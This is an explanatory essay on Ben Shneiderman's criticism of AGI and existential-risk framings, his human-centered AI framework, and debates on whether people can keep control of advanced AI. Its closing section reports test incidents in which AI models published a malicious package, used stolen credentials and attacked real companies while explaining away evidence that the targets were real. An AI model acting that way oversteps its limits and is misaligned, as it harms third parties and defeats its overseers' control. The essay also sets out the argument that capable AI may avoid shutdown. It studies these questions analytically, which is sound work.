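# Ben Shneiderman's Criticism of Existential-Risk and AGI Framings of AI

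## Who Shneiderman is and which argument is in dispute

Ben Shneiderman (born 1947) is an American computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Maryland, where he founded the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory in 1983. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how designers can make them faster, clearer and less error-prone to use. Since the late 2010s, Shneiderman has applied the field's lessons to artificial intelligence. He argues that designers should build AI as a tool that people direct and are responsible for, and he objects to describing it as a mind or a colleague. This sets him apart from researchers who think AI may soon surpass people in most respects and could escape people's control, possibly leading to human extinction.

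He does not regard himself as an opponent of the technology. When the *New York Times* profiled him in 2020 as a critic of AI, he praised the article but called himself "really an advocate of HCI and visualization", according to the Institute for Systems Research's *Shneiderman's human-computer interaction advocacy profiled in The New York Times* (2020). (HCI is the usual abbreviation for human-computer interaction.)

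### Direct manipulation and the debate with Pattie Maes

In 1982 Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for a style of interface in which people act on visible objects by pointing at them, see the effect at once, and can undo it. Someone who drags a file into a folder watches it move and can drag it back. Shneiderman's textbook *Designing the User Interface*, first published in 1986, turned this approach into general advice. One of its eight "golden rules" is to make users the initiators of actions rather than the responders, and another is to make actions easy to reverse. Much of his later writing on human control of AI extends these two rules to more powerful machines. Human control here means that people can set a system's goals, see what it does, and stop or reverse it.

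Pattie Maes, who ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, posed a serious challenge to the rules when she debated Shneiderman at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Maes described a software agent as a program that learns one user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, and keeps running while the user does something else. She argued that computers now gave new users with little training access to a vast, changing network, and that overloaded people delegate. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, let a student set an asking price of $12 for a second-hand CD, a minimum of $9 and a limit of two months, then leave the haggling to an agent. Maes compared this to leaving a car with a mechanic, where the owner gladly gives up control of the details.

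Shneiderman spoke first and made his case with demonstrations. One plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders and showed odd lines that his team had first taken for a bug. The lines turned out to be drug arrests from one day in one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person can spot in a tenth of a second.

His deeper objection was that presenting software as a humanlike agent misleads designers, deceives users and weakens users' sense that they are responsible for the outcome. He wanted it to be clear that "either programmers or operators are the cause of computer failures". He illustrated this with a mishap at the second debate. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Meanwhile, an acquaintance was taking photographs with it, and nearly all of them came out blurred because he did not know that the camera focused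 only on a small central area. Shneiderman took some of the blame for failing to explain the camera and thought the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer might share it, but he did not blame the camera.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the billing of their debate implied. Maes held that agents complement good interfaces, that users must be able to bypass them, and that people should take responsibility for the agents they use. She saw no reason to think responsibility was more of a problem for agents than for software in general. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive algorithms could run out of sight, as they do in a car engine, as long as what the user sees stays predictable.

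In the published excerpts, neither speaker discussed machines more capable than their users, but one of Maes's replies bears on that later question. Asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she had concentrated on uses where an error does little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. A bad film recommendation, for example, is harmless. Her case for delegation therefore did not extend to high-stakes systems. For those, Shneiderman insisted on predictability. He warned that operators who cannot predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them.

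### Human-centered AI

Shneiderman calls his mature position human-centered AI (HCAI), a programme for AI that increases what people can do and leaves them in control and responsible. In *What alchemy and astrology can teach artificial intelligence researchers* (2019), he set out an early version for general readers and complained that dreams of humanlike, largely independent machines had distracted researchers from systems that enhance human abilities. The fullest statement is his book *Human-Centered AI* (Oxford University Press, 2022).

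The book opens with popular visions of AI, some hopeful and some frightening. Shneiderman (2022) writes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that reprints the introduction, that in both kinds "people are no longer in charge; the machines rule". He proposes a third future of "supertools", powerful AI-based tools that a person directs and answers for. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can score high on both. He also says the approach will "reduce the prospects for out-of-control technologies". Shneiderman thus accepts that technology can get out of control and thinks good design makes this less likely.

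Much of his thinking since then has appeared in notes to an email list, the HCAI Google Group. He began writing them in March 2021 for a few dozen colleagues. By the 100th note, in spring 2023, the list had more than 3,000 subscribers and the notes totalled about 120,000 words, according to his history in HCI International's *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*. Each note drew between five and twenty responses, and he summarised the disagreements in the next one. The notes came weekly at first, but after the 100th they averaged about one every three weeks, up to the 155th on 30 March 2026.

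In the same history, Shneiderman wrote that HCAI was "still a minority position", though yearly mentions on Google Scholar had risen from 12 in 2017 to 1,524 in 2022. A Wikipedia administrator had removed his article on the subject as "not really notable yet".

### The loss-of-control argument

The argument that Shneiderman's views bear on uses three terms that writers often run together.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usage owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in Skeptic magazine, describes a risk that "threatens to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life". His definition also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose any chance of a good future.

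Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers differ over which tasks count and how well a machine must do them, so they can disagree about whether a system is AGI even when they agree about what it does.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. A system could count as AGI without being superintelligent, though many who worry about AGI expect it to lead to superintelligence.

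With these terms in hand, the usual argument runs as follows:

1. People may build AI more capable than themselves, perhaps soon.
2. Such AI may act on goals that nobody intended, because developers cannot yet specify or check a system's goals reliably.
3. People may be unable to stop or correct it. A system does worse at almost any goal if someone switches it off, so competent pursuit of the goal could include avoiding shutdown.
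4. The result could be catastrophic, up to and including human extinction.
5. The risk therefore deserves priority now, before such systems exist.

Bostrom's best-known illustration connects the middle steps of the argument. A machine built to make paperclips runs out of raw material and starts using whatever atoms are nearby, including those in people. The machine has a badly chosen goal, great ability and, as *Skeptic* remarks, apparently no off switch, but it has no malice.

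Steps 1 to 4 are claims only about what may happen, and the argument does not depend on any of them being likely. Its proponents hold that a modest chance of losing everything is enough to justify effort now. Step 5 is a different kind of claim because it depends on how probable the catastrophe is, whether early work would help, and what else the same effort could achieve. Someone could grant that AI might one day escape control and still reject step 5.

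Versions of the argument vary considerably in strength. The March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a passage that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes. A one-sentence statement on extinction followed two months later. In October 2025, several Nobel laureates and celebrities signed another warning, about superintelligence, as The World reported in *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025).

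*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives a more cautious version. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the evidence, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated its advisory panel. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the review treats autonomous systems as especially risky because they make it harder for people to step in and limit damage. That concern is close to what Shneiderman told Maes about control rooms in 1997. He disagrees much more with the people who warn of catastrophe when the claim is about minds that replace humanity.

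### What Shneiderman has said about it

Shneiderman's texts address some of the five steps at length and others hardly at all. On steps 1 and 2, he rejects the usual description of the machines. His *Human Centered AI* (2021), an essay in a science-policy magazine, denies that autonomous machines could surpass or replace "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". His *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026) reserves goals and intentions for people and calls any computing machine "just a tool (or a supertool)". Both texts make claims about what AI is and how people should speak of it, but neither predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given year.

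Readers sometimes need to distinguish Shneiderman's own words from those he passes on. For example, the description of AGI as "poorly defined" comes from the paper "How AI Fails Us", for which he expressed enthusiasm in the 2023 history.

He has written most about step 3, since the whole HCAI programme concerns how to keep people in control of highly automated systems. On step 5, his 2019 complaint about distracting dreams already implies a view about where effort should go. He has nonetheless long paid attention to risk. The University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI* describes a National Academies workshop series on the human and organisational side of AI risk management, which he and Mona Sloane co-chaired. In 2022 he argued in *Scientific American* that people should heed both optimistic and pessimistic outlooks on AI, though the pessimistic ones that Maryland Today's *Op/ed*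 summary mentions are threats to privacy and a drift towards political tyranny.

Shneiderman gave his most direct recorded answer on extinction on 28 June 2024, after a lecture to the Philosophical Society of Washington. According to the minutes in PSW Science's *Human-Centered AI* (2024), someone in the audience called AI a greater danger than nuclear weapons and wanted to know how soon the shift that would end in humanity's destruction might come. Shneiderman disagreed with that assessment. He recognised malicious actors, biased training data and flawed software as real threats, and said he would rather spend his time designing AI with positive outcomes.

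The wording is the recording secretary's, and it leaves unclear whether Shneiderman was rejecting the comparison with nuclear weapons, the prospect of extinction, or both. The list of threats more clearly reflects his settled view, since nearly the same three appear among the founding ideas of the Google Group. All three threats come from people's intentions or faulty engineering. A capable system that pursues the wrong goal could perhaps count as flawed software, but he did not make that connection.

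Shneiderman says little about extinction itself in these essays, notes and talks. He doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, a date for AGI or a step-by-step rebuttal of the loss-of-control argument, and he says little about step 4 beyond that one reply in 2024.

Two other statements suggest that Shneiderman is not simply dismissive. In 2023, looking back on ChatGPT's arrival, he called it impressive as a supertool but wanted stronger guardrails, oversight and regulation. He also wrote that he "sided with those who sought to pause dissemination, while continuing development". The open letter of March 2023 had called for something close to the opposite, a halt to the largest experiments. Pausing dissemination makes sense if the main danger is what a flawed product does to its users, whereas someone who fears that the next system will be uncontrollable has more reason to stop the training.

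The second statement is from July 2026, when Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the chair of the International AI Safety Report, gave the opening keynote at a human-computer interaction conference in Montreal. Shneiderman introduced him. In his account, published in HCI International's *Successful conclusion of HCII 2026* (2026), Shneiderman called the talk "powerful and thought-provoking" and repeated Bengio's warning about "imminent dangers from AI systems" without disputing it. He found three of Bengio's goals admirable: AI that verifiably causes no intolerable harm, shared power over it, and an even spread of the wealth it creates. He doubted that those goals could be reached, given the "profit-driven decisions by current leaders". Praise for a medal-winner at the award ceremony is weak evidence that Shneiderman had changed his mind, and he did not endorse any claim about extinction.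 He promised the Google Group a further note on Bengio's report.

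## Why Shneiderman rejects AGI as a goal and agency as a description of machines

Shneiderman makes three claims that are easy to confuse: AGI is poorly defined, imitating people is a poor design goal, and machines have no intentions and bear no responsibility. A reader can accept any of them and reject the others. None is a forecast of how capable AI will become, although Shneiderman has sometimes written as if a forecast followed from them.

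### The definition of AGI

Shneiderman has mostly relied on other people's arguments about the definition of AGI, chiefly those in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which he praised in his 2023 HCI International history. *How AI Fails Us* criticised what it called "actually existing AI", the kind that the largest laboratories fund and build. It quoted OpenAI's mission statement, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

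They objected that this definition depends on what counts as valuable work, which keeps changing. Programming and financial modelling pay well today but would have made no sense to employers not long ago, and economists long left housework out of their accounts. They also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that machines can have more or less of. People solve problems largely through conversation, institutions and shared memory, and different designs suit different tasks. Many of the seven authors therefore thought AGI too vague even to oppose, and worried that attacking it would make it look like a meaningful aim.

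This is a good objection to a mission statement. It also applies to forecasts, because two people who give different dates for AGI may be predicting different events. It is a much weaker objection to the loss-of-control argument, which doesn't depend on the term AGI. That argument assumes a system good enough at particular things, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, that its operators cannot reliably stop it. Researchers can test for each of those abilities without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

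### Imitation as a design goal

The claim about imitation is more Shneiderman's own. In his 2019 essay, he compared researchers who pursue humanlike machines to alchemists, who hoped to turn lead into gold, cure every disease and live forever. Charlatans among the alchemists may have taken princely money that would have been better spent on early chemistry. He counted human-level computer intelligence and the "singularity", meaning machines superior to people in every way, among the tempting dreams. They seemed to him "counterproductive wishful thinking and B-level science fiction". His examples of failure were humanlike machines such as Honda's Asimo and Hanson Robotics' Sophia, which had drawn plenty of press attention but had "little commercial future". Search engines, online shops and phones with built-in translation had succeeded without imitating people.

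The comparison with alchemy works better as an argument about priorities than as a prediction. Physicists can now turn minute amounts of lead into gold in a particle accelerator, at great expense. The alchemists' goal was therefore physically possible, but their methods could not achieve it and pursuing it was a poor use of money. But the phrase "wishful thinking" implies that human-level AI will not arrive, and the essay supports that prediction mainly with the disappointing record of earlier attempts.

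Shneiderman made the point more calmly in a 2020 paper, *Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals*. The emulation goal is to understand human abilities and build machines that match or beat them. The application goal is to build products and services that many people will use. He accepted both as legitimate and objected only that assumptions from emulation research carry over into product design, so that a team builds a humanlike robot where a plain appliance would serve better. In the 2021 essay, he wrote that conventional AI might give an older person a robot that carries dirty plates to the kitchen, whereas he would build a small dishwasher into the dinner table so the person could slide the plates in unaided.

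Siddarth and colleagues give an economic reason not to aim for human parity. Machines replace the most workers when they perform near human level, because a machine far worse than people at a task cannot replace them and one far better does work they could not have done anyway. Near parity, a small improvement can put people out of work while adding little to what society can produce. Their example of a better choice is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Computers already outperformed people at that task, and AlphaFold's results help medical researchers do their own work.

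The commercial part of Shneiderman's argument has weakened since 2019, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini imitate human conversation and are among the best-known AI products. They do not refute his prediction, which was about humanlike robots, but they do show that products that imitate people can sell. His case now depends on whether imitation is good for users and society.

People who fear loss of control can accept all of this. If highly autonomous, humanlike machines are a poor goal, they have one more reason to oppose building them. Siddarth and colleagues themselves find it odd that the field calls for powerful autonomous systems and also names them as the main source of long-term risk.

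### Tools, teammates and agents

Shneiderman has denied that machines have intentions since the Maes debate, and the denial has a practical purpose. Shneiderman argued in 2021 that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they, not the machine, are responsible for the result. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* applies a similar concern to companies. Responsibility seems less clear when people say that a system "decided" something than when they say that a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

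*From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review from January 2026, traces the disagreement over wording to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined people and computers as partners and Douglas Engelbart imagined computers as extensions of the people using them. The review calls Shneiderman the most vocal modern proponent of Engelbart's side.

Years after the Maes debate, Shneiderman discussed the subject by email with Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how pilots and other operators keep track of what automation is doing. Shneiderman argued that people and computers are very different, and that the word "supertool" would steer designers towards what computers do distinctively well. Endsley, who favours the teammate metaphor, wrote that "with today's technology" Shneiderman was "quite right" that AI lacked any teammate-like qualities. But Endsley asked whether teaming with AI might become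 possible or desirable later, and what capabilities it would take. Better machines could therefore reopen the question for Endsley, but less easily for Shneiderman, whose argument rests on a lasting difference between people and computers. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in an engineering journal, shows that specialists were still divided about three years later.

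In 2023, Shneiderman had an email debate with Michael Muller, a human-computer interaction researcher at IBM, about anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to machines. Shneiderman cited the exchange in his HCI International history as a good example of vigorous, respectful disagreement.

Shneiderman's exchange with Chirag Shah in March 2026 is the most revealing, because Shah already agreed with him on much. Shah studies how people look for information. A few months earlier, he and Lynda Tamine had argued that the phrase "human-AI collaboration" misrepresents what happens when someone uses a chatbot to find something out. Shneiderman wrote to Shah that calling software an "agent" had raised computers to the level of people and caused many of the misconceptions Shah described. He suggested "just a tool (or a supertool)" instead.

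Shah accepted this as a description of what AI is, but thought "just a tool" might understate the practical stakes. A hammer does not change what its users believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn, or make it unclear who deserves credit and who is accountable. Shah wrote that AI systems do all of this even though they don't have agency, "precisely because they are deployed as if they do". Shah preferred "supertool". Shneiderman described the debate in a conference talk that month and proposed a chatbot interface with visible controls and no suggestion of a humanlike agent.

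In the same note, Shneiderman reported an experiment that supports Shah's warning. Myra Cheng and colleagues had just published a study in *Science* of chatbots that flatter their users. People who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship, yet they rated those answers as higher in quality. Shneiderman was particularly interested that users became less willing to accept responsibility for their actions. This finding is awkward for him because the tool metaphor is supposed to keep responsibility with the user. Telling users that a chatbot is a tool may help, but the software can still weaken their sense of responsibility.

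Endsley, Muller and Shah all study how people work with computers, as do several members of a panel on human-centered AI that Shneiderman joined. Schmidt, Giannotti and colleagues describe the panel in *Artificial Intelligence for Humankind*. Shneiderman has had no known direct exchange with a proponent of the loss-of-control argument, and the closest he came was introducing Bengio in July 2026. He also has an indirect link to Allan Dafoe, who had already defended concern about existential risk in print. Shneiderman praised a paper for calling AGI poorly defined, and Dafoe is thanked in its acknowledgments for his comments.

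### Harmful objectives without intentions

Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, wrote that defence with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They were answering Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had argued that few experts regard superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Etzioni's view of machines is close to Shneiderman's. In the Communications of the ACM article *Can AI Make the Team*, Etzioni says that calling AI a partner anthropomorphises it and is a mistake.

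Much of *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) concerns a survey in which Etzioni asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away, which Etzioni treated as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had given that answer himself and was still worried. The paper argues that the danger comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because the results could be unpredictable and perhaps irreversible. This danger does not require a "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". In his published response, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and said that time would tell on the rest.

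An optimisation process is a procedure that searches among possible actions for the one that scores best on some measure. It requires little in the way of a mind. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a program chooses which post to show by maximising C, the predicted chance of a click. Readers and the company really want V, the value of the post to its reader. A post explaining a local election has C = 0.04, and a post that falsely blames a minority for a crime has C = 0.09. The program shows the false post every time, though it has no opinion about the minority and no wish to harm anyone. C may track V fairly well for most posts, but the posts with the highest click rates may be bad for readers, and a program that searches harder will find more of them.

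This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop reflecting what people care about once someone optimises for it. Siddarth and colleagues give the real example of Facebook, whose pursuit of user engagement they say helped fuel a genocide in Myanmar. They apply the same reasoning to Bostrom's paperclip machine and conclude that the problem mainly affects systems that pursue ambitious goals autonomously and with few constraints. The paper Shneiderman endorsed therefore contains a version of step 2 of the loss-of-control argument, in which a system acts on a goal that nobody intended.

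The paper recommends limited systems embedded in human institutions, a different remedy from the one most AI safety researchers prefer. Yet it credits Russell's later proposal that machines should remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people, and notes that this undermines the aim of autonomy. Russell and Shneiderman are therefore closer on the design of safe machines than their language suggests.

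One of Shneiderman's own examples also involves harm without intention. In October 2018 a sensor failed on a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max, and the automatic controls steered the aircraft downwards. The pilots could not work out how to override them. Shneiderman used the crash to show why operators need interfaces that let them take over quickly. He could correctly add that the software's only objective was the one its designers built in, so people must answer for the crash. But deciding who is to blame for a harmful objective doesn't make the system easier to stop.

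These examples fall well short of the disaster Bostrom describes. The click-maximising program has no representation of the engineers who could switch it off, and it can affect them only by showing them posts. To prevent its own shutdown in pursuit of a higher score, a system would need to predict the shutdown, have some means of blocking it, and be competent enough to succeed. The absence of intentions does not settle whether AI could become that competent.

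### The 2021 claim and the mathematics of 2026

In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman makes his boldest claim about capability, that machines could not surpass or replace "any meaningful notion" of people's intelligence, creativity and responsibility. The claim groups responsibility with intelligence and creativity, although they are different kinds of qualities. Intelligence and creativity show at least partly in what someone can do, but people and laws confer responsibility, and a machine does not acquire it by getting better at its work. The phrase "any meaningful notion" also makes the claim hard to test, since a defender can always say that what a machine has achieved was not meaningful intelligence.

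Shneiderman wrote that machines trained on data "repeat the past, including its mistakes", and that they fail in new situations because they lack common sense and higher cognition. He cited as an example Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008 and predicted outbreaks from searches for things such as tissues and flu medicine. It worked until people changed how they searched and Google changed its algorithms.

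Mathematics is a hard test for these remarks because a proof that settles an open problem is new by definition and others can check it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

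The LessWrong writer djbinder tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) and found no support for it. Among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

As a claim about intellectual performance, the 2021 sentence is wrong about mathematics, where AI has solved problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Shneiderman could reply that people posed the problems, built the systems and decided what would count as a solution, so the agents were supertools. That reasonably describes whose project the work was, but it does not support his claim that machines could not exceed human intelligence. His praise for people's ability to formulate problems is better supported. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and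 Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

By the standards of his 2021 essay, Shneiderman ought to revise the claim. In it, he sides with empiricists, who keep refining their beliefs as realities change, and faults the statistician Ronald Fisher for rejecting early data on the risks of smoking.

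The same results do little to weaken his other views. The unevenness that Kapoor and colleagues describe makes AGI harder to define, because a system can settle a Millennium Prize problem and still do poorly at work that is harder to check. A proof also does not show that imitating people is a good way to design products. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Both sides treat this as a question about what people and a company did, as Shneiderman would. The proof does not settle whether the agents had intentions, which is a question for philosophers. But even without intentions, a system that can find such a proof could also be very capable at pursuing a badly chosen objective.

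## Whether people can keep control of highly automated AI

A capable system with a bad objective would be less dangerous if people could see what it was doing and stop it. Shneiderman proposed a design framework for keeping people in control, which he published in February 2020 and expanded in his 2022 book. He developed it with cars, cameras and medical devices in mind.

### Automation and control as separate dimensions

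In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has only a limited time to veto it. From level 7 the computer acts first, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. The Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars have the same trade-off, and Shneiderman admits he repeated it in his own writing.

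He now treats the scale as a mixture of how much of the task the machine does and how much control a person keeps.

A phone camera shows why the answers can differ. The software sets the aperture and focus, balances the colours and compensates for shaky hands. The photographer chooses the subject, framing, zoom and moment. The screen previews the picture, so if the autofocus picks a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can tap on the person. The photographer can also crop the picture or change its brightness afterwards. No single level on the ten-level scale fits the camera, because it is near level 10 for correcting hand-shake and level 1 for choosing the subject.

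Separating the two questions gives four combinations:

| Human control | Automation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines |
| Low | High | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |
| High | Low | Bicycles, pianos |
| High | High | Phone cameras, lifts |

Shneiderman usually aims for high control with high automation, but he allows exceptions. An airbag has to inflate without human control because no one could react in time, and piano playing calls for little automation because people want to do it themselves. He accepts machines that act without human control in the moment, as long as their makers test them extensively and keep monitoring them in use.

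Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 Max, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The designers believed that the automatic system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and pilots got no training in how to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes. Engineers prevent some of these with interlocks, such as the one that stops a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. A hospital pain pump combines human control with an automatic limit. The patient squeezes a trigger for more morphine, and the pump will not deliver another dose for the next six to ten minutes.

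In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, an essay for the National Academy of Engineering, Shneiderman (2022) advised designers to divide a job into tasks and decide the degree of control for each. A car, for example, can do most of the parking, and cruise control can hold a speed the driver chooses. Emergency vehicles require full human control, because the driver may have to follow a police officer's hand signals.

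The essay also divides control by timescale. Automatic systems adjust an aircraft's engines every millisecond, pilots fly it minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers revise plans by the hour, and managers use recorded data to plan maintenance by the week. This is probably the most useful part of the framework for AI agents. People can't approve every action of a fast system, but they can still direct it over longer periods if it does nothing irreversible between checks.

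The chatbot interface Shneiderman proposed in March 2026 takes the same approach. Most users don't know that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles. A control panel beside the text box would show possible goals, styles, tones and formats, since people recognise an option more easily than they recall it. The panel would give users more control over what a chatbot writes, but would do little to control an agent that works alone for hours. The search researcher Ryen White wrote to him afterwards that questions of control were especially interesting now that AI was beginning to handle long, complex tasks.

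### From good design to avoidable loss of control

It is tempting to read the framework as a reply to the loss-of-control argument. That reply would go as follows:

1. Good design can combine high automation with high human control.
2. Designers should build systems that way, with independent oversight.
3. Doing so will make out-of-control technology less likely.
4. People can therefore avoid losing control of even very capable AI.

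Claims 1 to 3 are Shneiderman's, and claim 4 is a reconstruction. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) comes close to claim 4 when it describes human-centered AI as a way to reduce fears of existential threats. But those are the reviewer Ben Dickson's words, and reducing fear does not necessarily reduce the risk. Claim 4 also requires that designers will choose human control, that people can understand the systems they supervise, and that those systems will behave as designed.

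Shneiderman's own examples cast doubt on whether designers will choose control. Some supporters of self-driving cars are so committed to full automation that they provide no steering wheel or brake pedal. Others who want fewer controls argue that people make mistakes and that few users will bother to learn the controls. He replies that better interfaces can solve both problems and make products more reliable. That is plausible for cameras, where buyers notice a missing control. But buyers may prefer an AI agent that asks permission less often, at least until something goes wrong.

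Understanding automated systems is a harder problem, and Shneiderman's 2020 paper leaves part of it unresolved. People lose skills they no longer practise, and they struggle to stay alert when they rarely have to act. In *Human-controllable AI*, a chapter written from within the human-centered tradition, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand a system, intervene in it and trace responsibility. They warn that autonomous systems can act faster than people can react and in ways people struggle to follow.

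Shneiderman's remedies include control centres, where people watch many machines at once, and audit trails, which record what a system did. He notes that when trading algorithms cause a sudden market crash, managers with good logs can often repair the damage. His method relies on learning from failures and near misses. People who fear extinction worry about a failure that nobody would survive to learn from, so they need assurance before it could happen.

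The premise about behaviour fits older machines best. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts lifts and washing machines, which follow fixed rules, with AI systems that learn, produce uncertain outputs and can initiate actions. Camera designers have foreseen that a camera may focus on the wrong object and have supplied a way to correct it. Designers of a general-purpose agent cannot list its possible errors as easily.

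### Yampolskiy's argument that full control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes much further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI under any design. He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls onto the shoulder. Under "aligned" control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would be good for them.

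The passenger decides less as the car does more to interpret their orders. People who keep full control may give foolish or malicious orders, but they are no longer in charge if they hand control over. Yampolskiy concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety.

The argument's treatment of cases between full human control and full machine control is too brief. If a car pulls onto the shoulder instead of doing exactly what its passenger ordered, the passenger still has control in Shneiderman's sense, because the passenger set the goal and can still change it. Interlocks already block some foolish orders. Shneiderman also divides control by task and by time, which undermines the assumption that either the person or the machine must be in charge of everything.

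Yampolskiy also considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because he reasons that a solution for that case would cover the easier ones. This is sound, but easier cases may have a solution even if the hardest does not. He leaves those for future work and grants that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. His standard is also extreme, since he denies that partial safety exists where humanity's survival is at stake. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 1% would still be an enormous gain. He accepts that "Safer AI" is attainable, and Shneiderman promises little more than that.

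Yampolskiy quotes people who doubt that the control problem is impossible to solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single working design would refute it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that none exists. But Yampolskiy is right that nobody had proved the problem solvable either. Shneiderman's successful examples are all machines far simpler than the people who operate them, so they cannot show whether it is.

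### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 provide much better evidence about current systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions.

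Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Publishing required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

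Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. The model recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

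By September, Anthropic no longer blamed the test setup more than the models, as it had in July. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies biased reasoning, in which models explained away signs that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

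Someone who shares Shneiderman's outlook would start with what the people did. They asked for an attack, left the connection open, gave the models false information, set no limits on where to search and did not watch the logs in real time. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that security experts drew much the same lesson. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It defines "recklessness" in terms of what the models did, without implying that they had intentions.

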